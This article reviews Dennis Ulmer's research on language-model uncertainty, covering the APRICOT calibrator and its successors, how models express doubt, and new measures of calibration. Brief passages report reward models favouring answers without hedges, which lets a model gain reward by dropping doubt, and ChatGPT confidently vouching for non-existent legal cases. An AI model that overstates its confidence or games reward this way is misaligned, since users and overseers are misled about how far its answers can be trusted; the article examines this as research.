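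The last column of the table shows results when the calibrator was given only the question, without the answer. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, removing the answer barely reduced the AUROC, because the calibrator had mostly learned which kinds of questions GPT-3.5 tends to get wrong. APRICOT might therefore give similar scores to two conflicting GPT-3.5 answers to the same trivia question. In the other three cases, including the answer clearly helped. Adding the target model's step-by-step reasoning did not reliably improve the scores, and for GPT-3.5 on CoQA it lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.72.

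*Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) trains a small model to estimate a large model's confidence from the question, before the large model runs. A system can then use that estimate when deciding whether to pass the question to the large model.

APRICOT also requires answers that someone can mark right or wrong. Ulmer notes in the thesis that summaries, translations and open-ended texts have no such clear standard. The calibrator is a pretrained text model, so it may also be unreliable on unfamiliar questions.

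### Tests and successors of APRICOT

Vicuna v1.5 and GPT-3.5 are now several generations old, but Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025) tested APRICOT on 12 somewhat newer open models in *Influences on LLM Calibration*. The models had 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the tests used four question sets and four prompt styles. APRICOT's ECE stayed fairly stable regardless of a model's accuracy, while the ECE of text probabilities and verbalized confidence rose as accuracy fell. This supports training a separate calibrator.

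Xia and colleagues' results give less support to APRICOT's clustering. They proposed their own calibrators, which came first more often than APRICOT, although no method was best in every test. Their best calibrator overall reads the answers of a single target model and is trained directly to predict whether each is right. It uses focal loss, a training objective that puts more weight on examples the calibrator gets badly wrong. A better objective may therefore make clustering unnecessary. However, the researchers counted how often each method came first, which doesn't show how large its lead was.

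*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) classifies APRICOT as a supervised method, separate from methods that need no training. This difference matters for the original comparison because APRICOT learned from 12,000 marked answers on each question set, while verbalized confidence used none. In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) defend the use of such data on the grounds that developers should already have it, since they have to evaluate any confidence score on marked answers before relying on it. The argument is reasonable for a company with a well-defined task, but less so for a general chatbot whose users can ask about anything.

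Mbacke and colleagues call APRICOT the closest earlier work to their own. They look up the most similar past questions, rather than forming clusters, and check whether the target model answered them correctly. A simple classifier that combines this record with existing uncertainty scores consistently did better than those scores alone. They also tried adding question embeddings, as APRICOT does, but found no consistent improvement. They suspect that embeddings contain too many numbers for a simple classifier to learn from with limited data.

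Two papers from September 2026 also present methods that learn from a model's past successes and failures. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* trains a small companion model on answers that the main model produces during its own training. The companion needs access to the main model's internal states, so it doesn't work for black-box models, and it doesn't change the main model's statements of confidence.

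*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) covers much newer models. Its estimates had an AUROC of 0.971 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.963 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A variant that makes its estimates in advance had 0.909 and 0.892, respectively. The tasks differ from APRICOT's, so the numbers are not comparable, but here too, much of the signal was available beforehand.

The paper also applied the method to AppWorld, a test in which AI agents carry out tasks in simulated apps. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in 80.5% of its attempts. After the researchers set aside the 10% of attempts with the lowest confidence, the success rate of the rest was 89.2%. It would have been 89.4% if every attempt set aside had been a failure, so nearly all of them were failures.

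### Training on generated conversations

Ulmer's paper with Amazon used automatic judgements of generated text to select training data. Ulmer and colleagues had a language model with 30 billion parameters play a client and one with 7 billion play an agent, such as a shopkeeper or a doctor, who was supposed to follow a set series of questions. The models produced about 9,000 conversations. An automatic measure counted how many of the planned steps each conversation completed, and the researchers trained the agent on the best 5%. In 100 new conversations, the average number of completed steps rose from 2.15 to 2.54, and the share of conversations that reached a planned ending rose from 26% to 36%. The rise in finished conversations could be due to chance, but human judges also preferred this agent in all but one category. Training on a random tenth of the conversations brought no improvement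 on the automatic measure, so the selection mattered. The trained agent still sometimes ignored its instructions or returned to its opening question and got stuck in a loop.

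## How language models should express doubt

A confidence score helps users only if it reaches them in a form they understand. One option is verbalized confidence, also called verbalized uncertainty. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), Ulmer, Alexandra Lorson, Ivan Titov and Ulmer's former doctoral supervisor, Christian Hardmeier, argue that language models should express doubt more as people do. The word "anthropomimetic" comes from robotics and means "imitating humans".

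The paper opens with a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time. It used phrases such as "it's possible" in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

### How people signal doubt

Epistemic markers are words and phrases that signal a degree of certainty, such as "might" or "certainly". Their meaning is vague. In studies the paper reviews, people used or understood "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

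People also choose markers based on more than likelihood. They hedge more when they talk to someone of higher status, such as a manager, and when the consequences are serious. Listeners allow for this. In one study, they took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common, perhaps because they suspected the speaker of being tactful. Reputation matters too, since confident speakers are persuasive at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, while trust in speakers who hedge is more resilient.

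Numbers look more exact, but people round them. Someone who gives a 65% chance of rain is probably estimating, while 52% suggests a calculation.

Listeners protect themselves from false information by judging how reliable the speaker is and how plausible the claim is. Ulmer and colleagues argue that this works much less well with a chatbot. Users can't see how the model arrived at an answer, and they often ask because they don't know the subject.

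### Where models get their expressions of doubt

The researchers surveyed 53 papers on verbalized uncertainty published since 2022. Most of the methods (61%) used numbers, and only 19% worked uncertainty markers naturally into the answer. In 78% of cases, the method was simply to prompt the model for its confidence. Another 14% trained models on example answers that expressed confidence suitably.

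When a model is prompted to state its confidence, its answer may reflect habits from its training. To look for such habits, Ulmer and colleagues counted expressions of certainty in several kinds of text. The number 100 was especially common in newspaper articles, often in quotes from people who were absolutely certain of something. The number 50 was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers.

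They also examined four datasets that developers use to teach models to follow instructions. In three, strengtheners such as "certainly" outnumbered weakeners such as "might". But most markers in three of the four datasets were neutral or ambiguous, so this is only modest evidence of a bias towards confidence.

The evidence on preference training is stronger. At this stage, developers often train a reward model to predict which replies people prefer, then train the language model to get high rewards. Zhou and colleagues found that reward models gave plain statements higher rewards than statements with strengtheners, and gave negative rewards to statements with weakeners. A language model can therefore get higher rewards by leaving out expressions of doubt. However, Tian and colleagues found that preference training made token probabilities less well calibrated but improved the calibration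 of the confidence levels that models stated as numbers.

Markers that were common in the text collections also tended to be common in models' replies, with rank correlations (Kendall's τ) between 0.33 and 0.53. This is weak evidence that models pick up their markers from training data. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the models trained on these texts, and a word like "might" is common in most kinds of English.

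### Trivia questions from a king

To test the effect of social context, the researchers put 250 questions from TriviaQA to six commercial models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Command R+, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Medium. The paper's introduction says there were five. The prompts gave the models different roles, such as an employee who wanted to impress the boss or a suspect trying to dispel an interrogator's suspicion.

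With a neutral prompt, most models either did not state their confidence or expressed it only in words or only in numbers. When given a role in a strict hierarchy, such as a citizen answering a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. Calibration also varied widely between roles on the same questions, with an expected calibration error (ECE) as high as 44%.

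For markers, the researchers used Yule's Y, which measures whether a model strengthens its right answers and hedges its wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 100 answers:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthened | a = 40 | b = 10 |
| Hedged | c = 10 | d = 40 |

Y = (√(ad) − √(bc)) / (√(ad) + √(bc)) = (40 − 10) / (40 + 10) = 0.6

A value of 0 means the markers don't help separate right answers from wrong ones. A negative value means the model tends to hedge when it is right and sound sure when it is wrong. Results ranged from perfect use of markers to negative values.

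A perfect score can be misleading because Y equals 1 whenever either b or c is zero. For example, a model that strengthens 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and hedges only three answers, all wrong, scores 1. With 250 questions and models that may seldom hedge, some of the extreme values could depend on a handful of answers.

The roles are also rather artificial. If a developer tells a model to impress its boss, a more confident tone partly reflects that instruction. Still, the experiment shows that a model's stated confidence can change a lot for reasons unrelated to the question. A second test used 100 questions from each of several academic subjects and found similarly large differences between subjects. Neither test measures how large the errors would be in ordinary conversations.

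### Which human habits to copy

Ulmer and colleagues make several proposals:

- A model should use similar expressions for similar levels of confidence in every conversation, as individual people usually do.
- It should adapt to its users, who differ in how much they already know and how much risk they will accept.
- Developers should choose between words and numbers according to the purpose. Numbers suit decisions that require precision, but they can also suggest a precision that the estimate doesn't have. A vague word can be more honest about a vague estimate.
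- Researchers should study more languages. Data on how much confidence people associate with different markers are scarce in English and practically nonexistent elsewhere.
- A model should explain why it is uncertain. This is hard because there is no agreed standard for measuring a language model's uncertainty, let alone for tracing its causes.

They also suggest judging expressions of doubt by what happens when people act on them, in addition to whether the confidence matches the accuracy.

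Designers who want models to express doubt as people do must still decide which human habits to copy. People hedge to be polite to a superior, yet the paper treats similar behaviour in models as a bias. Consistency can also conflict with personalization. If a model expresses the same level of confidence as "probably" to a cautious user and "almost certainly" to a bold one, each may make a better decision, but the words no longer have a fixed meaning. Personalization could also encourage models to agree with their users too much. The paper cites a study by Sicilia and colleagues in which the user's uncertainty influenced the model's.

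One objection is that a chatbot that expresses doubt like a person will seem more human, and users will trust it in ways they shouldn't. Ulmer and colleagues reply that they don't want to make models seem more human. They think some anthropomorphism is probably inevitable when people talk to a machine, and that familiar expressions of doubt can reduce the risks.

This reply is only partly convincing. Even if some anthropomorphism is inevitable, developers still influence how much there is. The paper cites a finding by Løhre and Teigen that people see "I am 60% certain" as more agreeable and engaging, while "It is 60% certain" seems more trustworthy. A model's wording could therefore reflect its confidence without using "I". Experiments with users would be needed to show whether either style leads people to rely on models more wisely, and this paper only tested models.

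### When the answer changes but the confidence doesn't

A model needs a good estimate of its confidence before it can express that confidence well, and the usual measures can miss an important fault in the estimate. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), by Yuxi Xia, Ulmer and four colleagues, demonstrates this by simulating 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each. One artificial method gave all the answers to a question the same confidence, based only on how difficult the question was. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, although it was useless for choosing between two answers to the same question. APRICOT had a similar weakness on GPT-3.5's trivia answers, where it did almost as well without seeing the answer.

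The paper, from January 2026, adds three measures:

- Robustness is high if confidence stays the same when researchers reword the instructions and the model's answer keeps its meaning. It is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence scores.
- Stability uses the same formula for differently worded answers with the same meaning.
- Sensitivity is high if confidence changes when the meaning of the answer changes. It takes the average difference in confidence between the model's most common answer and its rarest one, and compares it with the average difference among versions of the most common answer.

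Suppose a model answers a question with "Paris", "It's Paris" and "Lyon". If the confidence scores are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, stability is 1 and sensitivity is 0.5. If all three scores are 0.7, stability is still 1 but sensitivity is 0.

Xia and colleagues tested ten methods on 11 language models and four sets of factual questions. The table gives results for five of the methods on one of these sets, PopQA, averaged over the models. P(True) prompts the model to judge whether its answer is true and takes the probability of the word "True" as its confidence. P(IK), short for "I know", estimates confidence from the model's internal state at the end of the question, before it has answered. The separate calibrator is the focal-loss calibrator from *Influences on LLM Calibration*.

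| Method | ECE | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text probability | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| P(True) | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| P(IK) | 0.08 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Separate calibrator | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

P(IK) ranked best overall across the old and new measures, despite a sensitivity of zero. It could help a system decide whether to pass a question to a stronger model, but it can't help choose between two answers. The calibrator's low sensitivity is more surprising because, unlike P(IK), the calibrator takes the answer as input.

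Sensitivity measures how much a method's confidence changes but not in which direction, so a method can have high sensitivity even if it gives the wrong answer the higher score. In the simulation, a method that gave random scores had a sensitivity of 0.18, higher than most of the real methods on PopQA, though its stability was only 0.72. A good method can also have low sensitivity when a model gives two different wrong answers, because it should give both a low score. Sensitivity is therefore only informative alongside stability and AUROC. The study leaves out methods that check whether repeated answers agree, because its own measures depend on repeated answers.

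### Ulmer's case for uncertainty research

In the introduction to the doctoral thesis, Ulmer gives safety as one reason to measure uncertainty. For instance, if a self-driving car can't read an important traffic sign, the driver could step in before the car acts on a mistake.

The thesis's final chapter begins with a 2023 lawsuit against the airline Avianca. The plaintiff's lawyers had used ChatGPT to find earlier cases, and six of the cases they cited didn't exist. When they asked ChatGPT whether one of those cases was real, it said yes. Ulmer then replies to four objections to research on uncertainty.

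Ulmer rejects the objection that models now work too well to need uncertainty estimates, arguing that no training set can cover every possible input and that developers were already starting to run out of high-quality text. The point about text is much weaker now because models have improved greatly since 2024, but the point about unusual inputs still holds. Ulmer adds that mistakes become harder to spot as a model's output becomes more convincing, so even a better model can need a warning signal.

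Another objection is that uncertainty estimates will improve by themselves as models grow. Ulmer accepts that there is some evidence for this but suspects that larger models mainly get better at the most common kinds of input. In the tests by Xia and colleagues, larger models did somewhat better on the three new measures, but the trend was often inconsistent across methods and models. The tests used models such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o, which are far behind the best models of late 2026, so the question remains open for current systems. *Confidence Comes from Experience* reports high AUROCs for newer models, but these were achieved with an added method, so they don't show that the models would do as well without it.

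Ulmer argues that before even a smarter model can learn to admit when it doesn't know something, someone has to work out when it should. Training it to refuse certain questions would only teach it which questions to refuse. People can't check its answers to everything, so it would learn the habit for common questions, while rare ones matter most. The thesis doesn't test whether the habit would carry over to rare questions. But some of the training methods in the 2025 survey support Ulmer's broader point, because they depend on uncertainty research. They estimate a model's confidence, for example by checking whether its repeated answers agree, and then train it to express that confidence.

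The last objection is that the estimates are unreliable. Ulmer calls this "not an entirely unfair criticism" but argues that imperfect estimates may still be better than none. That depends on how users respond, and a misleading estimate could be worse than none. Elsewhere in the thesis, Ulmer cites a study by Dhuliawala and colleagues which found that unreliable estimates can damage users' trust in ways that are hard to repair.

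In 2024, none of the large commercial language models came with uncertainty estimates, although OpenAI gave developers access to token probabilities. Ulmer speculates that customers weren't asking for such estimates, or that companies feared legal trouble if a harmful mistake came with a high confidence score.

Ulmer also argues that uncertainty estimates could help meet the EU AI Act's requirement that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, such as those used in medicine, education and law enforcement. Systems could use the estimates to flag unusual inputs and pass decisions to a person. This would only work if uncertainty rises when it should, and in Ulmer's experiments with hospital data it often didn't.

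The chapter also criticizes companies for keeping their training data secret, because outsiders then can't judge which inputs a model will handle reliably. In a 2019 master's thesis, Ulmer had already warned that the cost of large models would leave their development to rich companies and top universities, and that training them used a worrying amount of energy. The doctoral thesis presents uncertainty quantification as one way researchers can reduce the risks of AI, along with work on fairness, bias and interpretability.

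### Two other papers from 2026

A language model can answer from a document in its prompt or from what it learned in training. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained simple classifiers on a model's internal states to tell which source it was using. The classifiers reached F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy, of up to 0.96 out of 1, compared with at most 0.68 for classifiers given only the text. When a model relied on an irrelevant passage instead of its own knowledge, its error rate rose by up to 70%. Using the right source didn't guarantee a right answer. Each language model also needs its own classifier.

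Ulmer also co-wrote *Queer NLP* (Weber, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on language technology and LGBTQIA+ people. Sabine Weber is the first author, and Ulmer is one of 18 others who contributed equally. They found that the field is growing, but that researchers point out bias more often than they reduce it. Most of the papers in the survey were about English and didn't involve the people affected.
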